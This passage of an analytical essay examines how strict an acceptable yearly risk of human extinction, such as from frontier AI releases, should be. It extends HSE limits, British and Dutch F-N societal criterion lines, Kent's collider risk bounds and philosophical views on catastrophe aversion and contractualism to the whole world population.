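Anyone can check whether an ordinary risk limit is being met by counting deaths. HSE's upper limit for workers is one in 1,000 per year. In 1999/2000 the actual death rate was one in 21,438 in British construction and one in 12,984 in farming, forestry and inland fishing. Even dangerous industries therefore keep well within the limit, and a sudden rise in deaths would show if one of them had exceeded it.

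No such table can exist for extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat an extinction rate as unlikely if it would have left humanity only a one in ten chance of surviving so far. By that standard, ruling out a shared risk above one in a million per year would take about 2.3 million years without disaster. The hazard would also have to stay the same throughout, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months.

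High-energy cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, in collisions that resemble those in a particle collider. One group of physicists used the Moon's survival to set bounds on the danger from the Brookhaven collider. These bounds depend on assumptions about how closely the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones. Kent also calculated that if the risk were as high as the stated bounds, the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence against a risk of that size.

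The Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, which is evidence that particle colliders are safe, but nature provides no comparable record for advanced AI. Evidence that an AI hazard meets a one-in-a-million limit would have to come from tests and arguments about the system itself, since the risk can't be inferred from the number of past deaths.

### Consent, and somewhere else to go

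People who live near a chemical works can object to it, vote against the councillors who approved it or, if they can afford to, move away. HSE proposes its criterion for large accidents particularly for cases "where there is some choice whether to accept the hazard or not". Its upper limit on individual risk is also ten times stricter for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, than for workers, who chose to take the job. Moving away would not protect anyone from a catastrophe that would reach everyone.

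Häggström compares a company that releases a powerful AI model to a taxi driver who wants to jump a canal bridge as it starts to open. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, but an AI company has asked very few or none of the 8 billion people at risk.

Arthur Compton, a leading physicist on the atomic bomb project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, which is close to the usual limit. Kent doubts that any real calculation could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, called it "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up. Compton had in effect set an individual risk limit for the whole of humanity himself. The interview apparently caused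 no controversy when a magazine published it in 1959.

Häggström discusses an objection from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to seeking everyone's consent to a shared risk, as a doctor seeks a patient's consent before an operation. If any one person can veto a project, no project that affects large numbers of people can ever go ahead. If individuals have no veto, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

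The arithmetic supports Hansson. Even if each person independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all 8 billion would agree would be about one in 3,000. A universal veto would also let one person deny everyone else a project's benefits, such as a cure for a disease, so it is not a neutral way to protect people who disagree.

Patients can accept different levels of risk because each decides about their own operation, but a shared risk has a single level for everybody. One limit can't match both Aaronson's 2% and the far lower figure that a cautious person might choose, and a rule that respected the most cautious person's choice would again give one person a veto.

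Häggström concludes that companies need democratic consent from the population as a whole, and that informed consent in the medical sense is the wrong model. He calls for elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters understand it, and he wrote in August 2025 that neither condition was met. Collective consent has worked on a smaller scale. Parliament discussed the risk from the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and after improvements ministers judged it just tolerable. In that case, the people at risk lived in the country whose parliament was deciding. A vote in the United States or China on the risks of AI would leave out most of the people at risk, and no worldwide electorate exists.

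Consent to one project also doesn't cover a long series of them. Häggström argues that if a 2% chance of extinction were acceptable for one AI release, the same reasoning would apply to the next model and to every competitor's. At 2% each, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Voters would have to approve a total risk for the whole programme, including releases by companies that do not yet exist.

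### The numbers that the surviving reasons give

Fairness still supports a ceiling such as one in 10,000 per year, because people keep their right to protection when everyone shares the risk. The arguments based on learning, death statistics and moving away no longer hold. Collective consent can replace the option of moving away, but only if someone builds the institutions for it. The comparison with background risk and the argument from few expected deaths still work if the baseline is the whole species, and both then give definite numbers.

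All three methods give limits far below one in a million per year. The asteroid test allows an annual risk of at most one in 100 million to one in a billion. Keeping expected deaths below one a year requires a risk of less than one in 8 billion, and applying the NRC's ratio to asteroids gives one in 100 billion to one in a trillion. These results differ by a factor of up to 10,000, so none of the methods is enough to establish the right limit. Someone who wants to keep one in a million has to count man-made dangers in the baseline or argue that the benefits justify a risk that is not negligible.

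## What limits follow when criteria for large accidents are extended to the whole population

Besides natural hazards and expected deaths, F-N lines can guide how small an extinction risk should be. Some safety regulators use these lines to limit how often accidents of each size may happen. Regulators drew them for places like chemical works and fuel depots, where a very bad accident might kill hundreds of people. Extending the lines to 8 billion deaths gives limits between 800,000 and 64 quadrillion times stricter than one in a million per year.

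### How an F-N line works

To test a plant, an analyst lists the accidents that could happen there, with the yearly frequency of each and the number of people it would kill. For each number N, the analyst adds up the frequencies of the accidents that would kill N or more people. For example, if a plant has a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a fire that kills 5 people and a one in 100,000 yearly chance of a toxic cloud that kills 200, accidents with 5 or more deaths have a yearly frequency of 1.01 in 1,000, and accidents with 6 or more have a yearly frequency of one in 100,000. These totals form a curve that falls as N rises, and the plant passes if the curve stays on or below the regulator's line at every N.

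TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, gives the general formula for such a line:

F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α

C is the highest allowed frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α sets how quickly the allowed frequency falls as accidents get larger. Engineers plot the formula on logarithmic axes, where each step is a factor of ten, so it appears as a straight line with a slope of −α.

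On a line of slope −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that the product of frequency and deaths is therefore the same number, C, at every point on the line. If a hazard has only one possible accident and touches the line, it causes C expected deaths a year, however many people that accident would kill.

A hazard with accidents of many sizes can have more expected deaths than that and still pass. An accident that kills k people adds its frequency to each of F(1) through F(k), so expected deaths equal the sum of F(N) over every N. If the curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths, the sum is C × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/1,000), or about 7.5 times C. Even if it follows the line up to 8 billion deaths, the sum is only about 23 times C.

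A criterion with a slope of −2 requires an accident with ten times the deaths to be 100 times rarer. TU Delft calls this slope risk averse and a slope of −1 risk neutral. The usual reason for the steeper slope is that the public minds 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 separate deaths on the roads.

Suppose a hazard has one possible accident, which is rare, has frequency f and kills N people. The variance of yearly deaths is then almost exactly f × N². On the steeper line, with slope −2, f equals C ÷ N², so the variance is C for every N and the standard deviation is also constant. A line with slope −1 keeps the average number of yearly deaths constant instead.

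### The British point and the Dutch line

Britain's criterion is the single point already mentioned, 50 or more deaths at a frequency of one in 5,000 per year. HSE took it from a study of what society had tolerated around the installations at Canvey Island. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumes the point lies on a line of slope −1, so C is 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01. The guidance puts the boundary of the broadly acceptable region 100 times lower, at a C of 0.0001.

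It also converts the upper line into expected deaths per year and gives the total as 75,000. If the unit is a millionth of a death, this matches the 7.5 × C worked out above, and the boundary is 0.075 deaths a year. Inspectors were to use expected deaths to guide their judgements because recent research had questioned giving explicit extra weight to large accidents. They were not to enforce improvements for societal risk alone.

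The Dutch numbers are in Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), a decree in the official gazette on safety around hazardous plants. It gives frequencies of one in 100,000 per year for accidents with 10 or more deaths, one in 10 million for 100 or more, and one in a billion for 1,000 or more. All three fit 0.001 ÷ N². The plant with the fire and the toxic cloud would pass the British line but fail the Dutch one, which allows an accident with 200 deaths only once in 40 million years.

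Officials who approved a plant, or housing near one, had to compare the plant's risk with these Dutch figures and explain their decision, but the figures were never a strict limit. The decree's strict limit is on individual risk, at one in a million per year for homes, schools and hospitals.

TU Delft describes a way to derive the Dutch line from a rule for the whole country. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed that expected deaths from an activity, plus three standard deviations, should stay below 100 × β a year. β is a factor for how voluntary and useful the activity is, from 100 for mountain climbing to 0.01 for living near a factory. For rare accidents with many deaths, the standard deviation is so much larger than the average that the average hardly matters. One site has a standard deviation of N√f. If there are 1,000 independent sites, their variances add up, so the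 national figure is √1,000 × N√f. With β at 0.03, the rule becomes

3 × √1,000 × N√f ≤ 3

which rearranges to f ≤ 0.001 ÷ N², exactly the Dutch line. This explains the slope only for someone who already accepts a cap on the standard deviation, and the committee chose the multiplier of three to express aversion to large accidents.

The Danish EPA's comparison *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* finds no specific argument for a slope of −2. It accepts that large accidents can overwhelm the emergency services and devastate a small community, but says nobody can quantify these effects.

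The agency also found that the countries it reviewed agreed on an individual risk of about one in a million per year for the general public but disagreed about large accidents. Flanders used the same slope as the Netherlands but allowed every accident to be ten times more frequent. France sorted accidents into classes of frequency and severity, with boundaries matching a slope of −2 in some places and −1 in others. German regulators used fixed accident scenarios and did not estimate frequencies. An earlier Danish proposal had a grey area between one in a million and one in 10,000 per year for accidents with 10 or more deaths.

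| Criterion | Slope | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, upper boundary, extended from the 50-death point | −1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flanders | −2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands, industrial sites | −2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

The British and Dutch lines differ by a factor of 100 for accidents with 10 deaths and by a factor of 10,000 for accidents with 1,000. Lines can also differ within a country. Staatsblad (2013) set the Dutch reference values for transporting dangerous goods by road, rail or water ten times higher than those for industrial sites.

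Some limits on catastrophic accidents do not depend on how many people would die. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The limit is the same for 20 passengers as for 400. The same hourly limit would allow a hazard that threatened all of humanity around the clock to have a chance of disaster of about nine in a million per year.

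Dutch national law stopped requiring the calculation behind the F-N comparison in January 2024. According to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, published by the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, officials still apply the individual limit at each location, but zones for fire, explosion and toxic clouds have replaced the societal test. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregels externe veiligheid conform de Omgevingswet* (2023) keeps the calculation and the reference line for that province's own decisions, because South Holland is densely populated and heavily industrial. The provincial government can still approve a project above the line for the sake of other interests, such as the energy transition, though it says this has rarely if ever come up.

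### When the societal limit becomes the stricter one

Suppose that a hazard has one possible accident, with yearly frequency f, and that the accident would kill each of the N people it reaches with probability c. Each person's individual risk is again f × c, and an individual limit requires this to be no more than L. The accident would kill about c × N people, so a societal line of slope −1 requires f × c × N to be no more than C. Dividing by N gives

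individual risk ≤ C ÷ N

For a hazard like this, a line of slope −1 works as an individual limit that tightens as the exposed population grows. It is stricter than the fixed limit L if

N > C ÷ L

The deadliness of the accident cancels out, so the crossover depends only on how many people the hazard reaches. Britain's upper boundaries, with C at 0.01 and L at one in 10,000, put it at 100 people, as do the lower boundaries of 0.0001 and one in a million. Above that number, the societal line is stricter than the individual limit. At 10,000 people, the upper societal line makes any individual risk above one in a million intolerable, yet HSE would call a risk just under that level broadly acceptable if it looked only at the individual.

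If an accident kills everyone it reaches, the crossover on a line of slope −2 is at the square root of C ÷ L. For the Dutch industrial rules, that is the square root of 1,000, or about 32 people.

In a flood protection example from TU Delft, a flood behind Dutch dikes would kill one resident in ten. The individual limit is a one in 100,000 risk of death per year, so the dikes may fail once in 10,000 years. The societal limit is a frequency of 0.11 ÷ N² per year, where N is the number of deaths. The two limits allow the same frequency when a flood would kill about 33 people, in an area of about 330 residents. In any larger area, the societal limit is stricter and sets the standard.

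### Eight billion people

For a hazard that would kill everyone, the calculation needs only the line and the size of the population. The British upper line gives

0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²

or one chance in 800 billion per year. At this limit, expected deaths are 0.01 a year, the same as for a chemical works that would kill 50 people once in 5,000 years. The Dutch line gives 0.001 ÷ (8 billion)², which is about 1.6 × 10⁻²³, or one chance in 64 sextillion (64 followed by 21 zeros). Expected deaths would then be about one in 8 trillion years.

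The slope matters far more than the constant C. Going from the Dutch constant to the Flemish one changes the result by a factor of 10, while going from the Dutch line to the British one changes it by a factor of 80 billion.

The slope also determines how a regulator should compare a pandemic that kills some people with a catastrophe that kills everyone. The three shocks compared earlier, which would kill 8 billion, 800 million and 8 million people, all impose an individual risk of one in a million per year, so each exceeds the British line by a factor of 800,000. On the Dutch line, that factor is 1,000 times larger for the shock that would kill everyone than for the one that would kill 8 million. Whether large accidents deserve that extra weight is a moral question, but all three shocks far exceed the British line, which gives them none.

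### Compton's figure and the collider at Brookhaven

There is no official F-N line for human extinction, but physicists have twice had to decide what chance of destroying the world was acceptably low.

Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb test and said that calculation put the actual chance slightly lower. Kent found no such figure in the Los Alamos analysis. The physicists who wrote it thought it unreasonable to expect a chain reaction between nitrogen nuclei in the air, and considered reactions in steam from the oceans even less dangerous. They noted a "distant probability" that a reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but did not estimate it. As far as Kent knows, Compton never tried to correct the published interview, so he probably made the reported remarks and presumably believed that three in a million was about the highest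 risk the wartime project could justify.

As an individual risk, three in a million lies between HSE's two boundaries, close to the lower one. But roughly 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected number of deaths was about 7,000. A British-style line for that population would have set a limit about 700,000 times lower than three in a million.

Half a century later, people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, which smashes gold nuclei together, could cause a "killer strangelet" disaster. For that to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, and small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to be negatively charged. The collider would have to make such a lump, and the lump would have to survive while ordinary matter slowed it down, then absorb nuclei in a runaway reaction until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists generally found the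 arguments against the early steps convincing.

Two groups also tried to bound the risk using evidence from cosmic rays in space. Wit Busza and colleagues based their bounds on the Moon's survival. Arnon Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of supernovae, since strangelets could also have destroyed stars. The table gives both groups' bounds for the collider's planned ten-year run, using Kent's figure of 6 billion for the world population.

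| Evidence | First published bound | Revised bound | Expected deaths if the risk equals the latest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernova rate, Earth destroyed quickly | 2 in 100 million | not revised | 120 |
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

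Dar's group called its result "a safe and stringent upper bound". Busza's group at first wrote that the two weaker Moon bounds left "a comfortable margin of error", although one of them allowed a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. After Kent criticised this, they removed the reassuring words and wrote that they would not try to decide what bound was acceptable. They considered the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still referred readers to that version.

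Kent guesses that careful physicists came to call a risk of one in 10,000 comfortable by misjudging how strongly the Moon's survival counts against it. On the most cautious assumptions in the first version, if a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon over its lifetime. The Moon's chance of surviving that would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero, so its survival rules out a near-certain disaster. But a disaster risk of one in 10,000 implies only one dangerous strangelet, leaving the Moon a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving. The small risk reduces the exponent instead of multiplying the tiny probability, so the Moon's survival doesn't rule out a one in 10,000 risk.

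Kent judges whether a bound is good enough by itself by asking whether we would go ahead if we knew that the risk was exactly that high. At the supernova bound, the expected number of deaths is 120, and he thinks no government would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The supernova bound also exceeds the extended British line, which allows a risk of about 1.7 in a trillion per year for a population of 6 billion. Spread over ten years, the supernova bound is 2 in a billion per year. Only the least cautious Moon bound, at 2 in a trillion per year, comes close to the line.

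### Three limits from expected deaths, radiation and future lives

Kent derives three limits of his own, each stricter than the one before.

One limit is a cap of one expected death. For the 6 billion people then alive, this means a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 6 billion, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The limit covers the whole experiment, so a collider that ran for ten years could run only a tenth of that risk each year. Kent says the total risk must be much smaller than 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to count as negligible.

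Kent next compares the collider with British policy on nuclear waste, which he reads as forbidding a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. That limit is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing it by a world population of 6 billion gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which he rounds to 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

The weakest part of this derivation is the number five. The policy limits the risk to each member of the critical group, and if an accident killed everyone in a group of 300, the same calculation would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The result also depends on the threshold. One in a million was only the level at which operators could stop looking for improvements, and using the radiation advisers' firm ceiling of one in 100,000 per year would give a limit ten times as high.

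Kent's strictest limit counts the people who would never be born. He supposes that about 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each for about a century. That makes

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

which is 10 million times the 10 billion lives lost at once. Dividing the radiation limit by 10 million gives 10⁻²² per year. Kent points out that the radiation advisers also wanted people in the future to have at least as much protection as people alive now. Their policy covered people who will exist and might be harmed, though, and he concedes that counting people who would never exist raises difficulties.

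The table compares these limits with the others for a hazard that would kill everyone. Kent's figures are based on a population of 6 billion, and the F-N lines are based on 8 billion.

| Rule | Assumption behind it | Highest yearly chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| British upper limit on individual risk | The number of people at risk makes no difference | 10⁻⁴ |
| Compton's reported limit | One official's judgement in wartime, for a single test | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (once) |
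| Broadly acceptable individual risk | A risk that is tiny for one person is tiny for the species | 10⁻⁶ |
| Asteroid test | A new danger may be as large as a natural one | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Less than one expected death | Six billion deaths are at least 6 billion times as bad as one | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ (whole experiment) |
| American reactor ratio applied to asteroids | A new danger may add a thousandth to the natural one | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ |
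| British societal line, upper boundary | Slope −1 holds from 50 deaths to 8 billion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |
| British societal line, lower boundary | The same, with the line 100 times lower | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| British radiation policy | The policy allows a one-in-a-million chance of five deaths | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Flemish societal line | Slope −2 holds from 10 deaths to 8 billion | 1.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Radiation policy with future lives | Another billion years of people count equally | 10⁻²² |
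| Dutch societal line | Slope −2, with a constant ten times smaller | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |

### Multiplying by the world's population

All the limits in the lower half of the table depend on multiplying a tiny probability by billions of people, which Alvaro de Rujula called "absurd". Kent sees why it might seem so, since a risk of 2 in 100 million is about a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, and most people ignore a risk that small.

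The shark comparison is a guide to how worried each person should be about their own death, not to decisions made on behalf of 6 billion people. Safety engineers do the same multiplication of individual risk by the number of people exposed when they calculate expected deaths for a chemical site. Anyone who accepts this for the site but rejects it for the planet has to explain at what population it stops being valid.

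Kent's argument assumes that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one, and that a risk of many deaths is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives. A critic could reject either assumption, but would then have to defend caring less about each death as the death toll rises.

### Benefits and progress

Critics also told Kent that his limits account for an experiment's harms but not its benefits, an objection he thinks is partly fair. It does not affect the comparison with 120 certain deaths, because people who would refuse to let the collider kill 120 people already know that it would advance physics. But it does weaken the case for the stricter limits, because an experiment might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a discovery that saves billions of lives, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would not clearly outweigh that. Remote harms are as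 easy to imagine as remote benefits, though, so this argument works only for someone who thinks science does more good than harm on balance.

The objection applies less to the British line than it seems to, because HSE took its 50-death point from installations that supplied fuel and chemicals. The point therefore already reflects the risk people would accept in exchange for useful industry. A technology with much larger benefits might justify a higher line, but a safety regulator would expect its developers to argue for that openly.

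Another complaint is that such strict limits would stop all progress and make life unliveable. Kent calls this defeatism. Regulators already widely use limits of one in a million, and he thinks the physicists could have greatly lowered their bounds with more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments. He accepts that some experiments would be delayed or never happen, and that a policy that proved impossible to apply consistently would need to change. His reply is persuasive for a limit near 10⁻¹⁰, which the least cautious Moon bound already meets, but much less so for 10⁻²² per year, because even that bound is 20 billion times too weak.

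Another objection is that people value more than survival. They climb mountains and ride motorcycles, so perhaps humanity should also accept some danger for a better life. Kent finds this arguable, but he knows of no other value shared widely enough to base a public rule on.

### When two tolerable plants are judged together

Statisticians also criticise F-N lines for a different reason, which applies even to ordinary factories. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that the lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent judgements. A plant fails if its curve crosses the line at even one point, however safe it is elsewhere, so the judgement depends on one extreme feature of the curve.

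Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example of the inconsistency. One system has an accident that kills 10 people about once in 10 years, and another has an accident that kills 100 about once in 100 years. Under a line of 1 ÷ N, each is exactly at the limit. If the two are judged together against a line of 2 ÷ N, they should also be exactly at the limit. But together they have accidents with 10 or more deaths 0.11 times a year, which is only 55% of the 0.2 that the line permits.

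If both accidents became 1.8 times as frequent, each system would fail the criterion when judged separately, but the pair would still pass. An operator could therefore make two intolerable plants tolerable by putting them under one permit. Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule of minimising the expected harm from accidents, including any extra weight people want to give large ones.

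This criticism does little to weaken the British figure for extinction. The inconsistency arises because the two systems have accidents of different sizes, so they touch the line at different places. Hazards that would kill everyone or no one all touch it at the same place. There, a slope of −1 is a cap on expected deaths, and such caps add up consistently.

Limits on individual hazards control the total risk only if someone tracks how many hazards there are. Britain's criterion applies to a single industrial site, so 20 companies that each ran a hazard at 1.25 × 10⁻¹² per year would together create 20 times that risk. The Dutch constant already allows for a country with 1,000 sites. Recalculating it for one hazard makes it 1,000 times larger, which raises the limit for 8 billion people to 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ per year.

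### Beyond the range of the lines

Applying these criteria to the whole population also means extrapolating from 50 deaths to 8 billion. HSE warns that its societal criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so it is hard to claim that they are valid for human extinction. Dutch law defined societal risk using only three death tolls, 10, 100 and 1,000, and 8 billion is 8 million times the largest.

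A limit line with a slope of −2 gives impractical results well before an accident threatens the whole population. If a flood would kill 100,000 people in a diked area with a million residents, the textbook's line of 0.11 ÷ N² would allow the dikes to fail only about once in 90 billion years. TU Delft mentions that planners could divide the national allowance differently among areas of different sizes.

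Some criterion lines end at a set frequency, and others at a set number of deaths. The Danish EPA suggests leaving out accidents rarer than somewhere between one in a billion and one in 100 million per year when planners estimate how far the worst consequences might reach. A Dutch handbook for such calculations uses one in 100 million. All the F-N results for 8 billion people are far below that cut-off. An analyst who followed the handbook would leave out an extinction scenario with a frequency of one in a billion per year, even though that is 800 times the frequency that the extended British line allows.

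A cut-off in deaths has the opposite effect. If a line ends at some maximum number of deaths and the regulator allows nothing beyond it, a hazard that could kill everyone is unacceptable at any frequency. Engineers who use this cut-off would therefore forbid a risk of extinction that engineers who use the other kind would ignore.

The Danish agency suggested that the line's slope could be −1 for accidents with up to about 3 to 5 deaths, which emergency services can handle normally, and steeper than −2 above 500 to 1,000 deaths, where emergency services could not cope and the damage to the local community would be irreparable. It thought these changes would rarely affect ordinary Danish plants. For a hazard that would leave no emergency services and no community, the same reasoning gives a limit stricter than the Dutch one.

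## Whether one chance of everyone dying is worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths

The choice between F-N slopes of −1 and −2 depends on whether deaths are worse when they happen together, and it changes the limit for human extinction by a factor of billions. Philosophers have asked whether a society should consider such deaths worse, and economists and psychologists have tested whether people do.

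A small case with two people and a fair coin separates the main views.

| Coin | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Person 1 dies, person 2 lives | Both die |
| Tails | Person 1 lives, person 2 dies | Both live |

Suppose two people face one of two plans. Under Plan A, exactly one of them dies, chosen at random. Under Plan B, there is an even chance that both die, and otherwise neither does. Each person has an even chance of dying under either plan, and expected deaths are one. Plan B is a shared risk. Plan A represents a scattered risk, although real scattered risks are usually independent, so the number of deaths would vary a little. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, argues that a plan like A raises the same moral issues as independent risks and is easier to analyse.

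There are two ways to judge such plans before the coin is tossed. Judging them ex ante means considering each person's prospects. Judging them ex post means considering how good each possible outcome would be, weighted by its probability.

### Counting expected deaths

Someone who counts only expected deaths has no preference between the plans. The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for counting this way in 1955. If you had to choose a plan without knowing which of the two people you would be, you would have an even chance of dying either way, so concern for your own survival would give you no reason to prefer A or B. Standard cost-benefit analysis gives the same answer, because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum of money per life.

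Another economist, Peter Diamond, raised the classic objection in 1967. Suppose person 1 dies whichever way the coin lands. Expected deaths are still one, so this plan ranks equal to A and B under Harsanyi's method, although it gives one person no chance of surviving.

Diamond's objection shows that the count leaves out fairness, but it does not distinguish A from B. A regulator can repair the count by giving extra weight to people with poor prospects, for example by adding up the square roots of everyone's chances of survival. The plan in which Person 1 is certain to die then scores 0 + 1 = 1, below A and B, which still tie at √½ + √½, or about 1.41. Rheinberger and Treich explain that any method that starts from individual prospects will tie A with B, because it does not compare how different people fare in the same outcome.

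### The case for avoiding two deaths at once

Catastrophe aversion favours plan A. The US President and Vice President don't travel together, so that one crash cannot kill them both. Flying separately doesn't change either one's risk and slightly raises the chance that at least one will die, but it makes losing both much less likely.

On a scale where no deaths count as 0, one death as −1 and two deaths as −3, the second death is worse than the first. Plan A, with one certain death, scores −1. Plan B, with equal chances of no deaths or two, averages −1.5.

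A planner who uses this scale will sometimes reject a plan that both people would choose. Suppose engineers improve plan B so that the chance of both dying falls from 50% to 40%. Each person would then be safer under B, but B scores −1.2, still worse than A's −1, so the planner sticks with A. The planner would switch only if the chance of both dying fell below one in three.

A defender can reply that each person's wish for B rests on ignorance. The planner knows that A will kill somebody but also leave somebody alive, and may value that survivor more than either person does when thinking only of their own chances. This reply is serious if the survivor matters to others, as a surviving Vice President does, but weaker if the two are strangers whose deaths would affect nobody else.

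Catastrophe aversion also makes the value of saving one person depend on how many other people will die. On the scale above, saving person 1 is worth 1 if person 2 is safe and 2 if person 2 will die anyway. According to Rheinberger and Treich, many scholars see this as a defect, because the fate of people whom a policy does not affect can change the policy's value.

Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, describe a case in which catastrophe aversion is harder to accept. A boat with four passengers is sinking, and its lifeboat holds two. The skipper, who will go down with the boat, can draw lots for the two seats or put all four passengers in the lifeboat, which would then have an even chance of sinking with everyone aboard. Either way, each passenger has a one-half chance of dying, and the expected number of passenger deaths is two.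 A catastrophe-averse skipper draws lots, leaving two people to drown for certain and giving up an even chance of saving all four.

### Equal outcomes and shared fates

Putting all four in the lifeboat appeals to people who care about equal outcomes, because the two people always end up alike under plan B, whereas under plan A one always dies so that the other can survive.

Schelling drew a related conclusion about the family choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective. He thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together, because that nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement. Gajdos and colleagues add the belief that death is easier to face in company. If it is, it would be better for soldiers to patrol a dangerous area as a group, even if patrolling separately would not change any soldier's risk or the probability of any possible death toll.

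Gajdos and colleagues use a factory example to show that whether people die alone or with others is a separate concern from the size of the death toll. Five workers have shifts, and an accident in any shift would kill everyone present. Under one rota, worker 1 has a one in four chance of dying alone. Under the other, workers 2 and 3 each have a one in eight chance of dying alone, and worker 1 shares shifts with workers 4 and 5. Each worker's risk of death is the same under both rotas, as are the chances of one death and of three deaths. The rotas differ in who risks dying alone. To capture this, they would have the regulator record, for every person, the probability of dying with exactly one other, with two others, and so on.

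The main objection to preferring plan B is that an outcome can be equal because everybody is dead. Bovens measures a dislike of inequality by averaging the square roots of people's well-being and squaring the result. If living counts as 1 and dying as 0, plan A scores (½)² = ¼ because exactly one of the two people always survives, while plan B scores ½ on average. A planner who uses this measure would still choose B if the chance of both dying rose to 70%, even though that would be worse for each of them. A catastrophe-averse planner makes the opposite mistake, accepting a higher risk for each person to reduce the chance that everyone dies.

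Bovens can also apply the same function to differences between outcomes instead of differences between people, and it then measures a dislike of catastrophe. This reverses the scores, with A at ½ and B at ¼. He doesn't think either concern is always the right one. He suggests that a policy analyst may care more about avoiding catastrophe if the worst that can happen is death, and more about inequality if the worst is ruinous medical bills.

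Grief gives a firmer reason than equality to prefer shared deaths, because it harms real people. But its weight is limited. Suppose that every death leaves ten mourners, each of whom loses a tenth as much as the person who died. The mourners' combined loss would then equal the loss of the person who died. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no mourners, so grief would make the scattered risk only twice as bad as the shared one.

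### What a plan's backers could say to each person

Contractualism, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right if we can justify it to every person it affects. It compares individual complaints one by one, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a large one. Contractualists disagree about when to measure a complaint that involves risk. In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick measures it beforehand, treating a complaint about a risk of death as a complaint about certain death, scaled down by how unlikely the death is. A and B give both people the same complaint, so on this view neither is preferable.

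*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out Frick's main argument with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed, so about 1,000 would die.

If full health is worth 10 to one child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then the safe vaccine is worth 8 to her and the risky one has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone acting for her sake would therefore choose the risky one. The same is true of each of the million children. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell every family that they did what was best for their child when they had to choose.

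The argument doesn't depend on the vaccine failing independently for each child. Suppose instead that the risky vaccine has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing for every child at once. Each child's prospects, including Ann's, are still worth 9.99, so on Frick's view the doctors should still choose it over a vaccine that would certainly keep all million children alive. Many people who accept the original choice would hesitate at this one. A contractualist can say that the hesitation comes from something other than what the doctors owe each child, such as the loss of a whole generation. If that is correct, a theory about what we owe to individuals can't settle how bad it is for all of them to die.

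Like Frick's contractualism, an individual risk limit compares people's risks one at a time and never adds them up. His view is therefore one of the better defences of such a limit, but neither takes account of whether everyone would die together.

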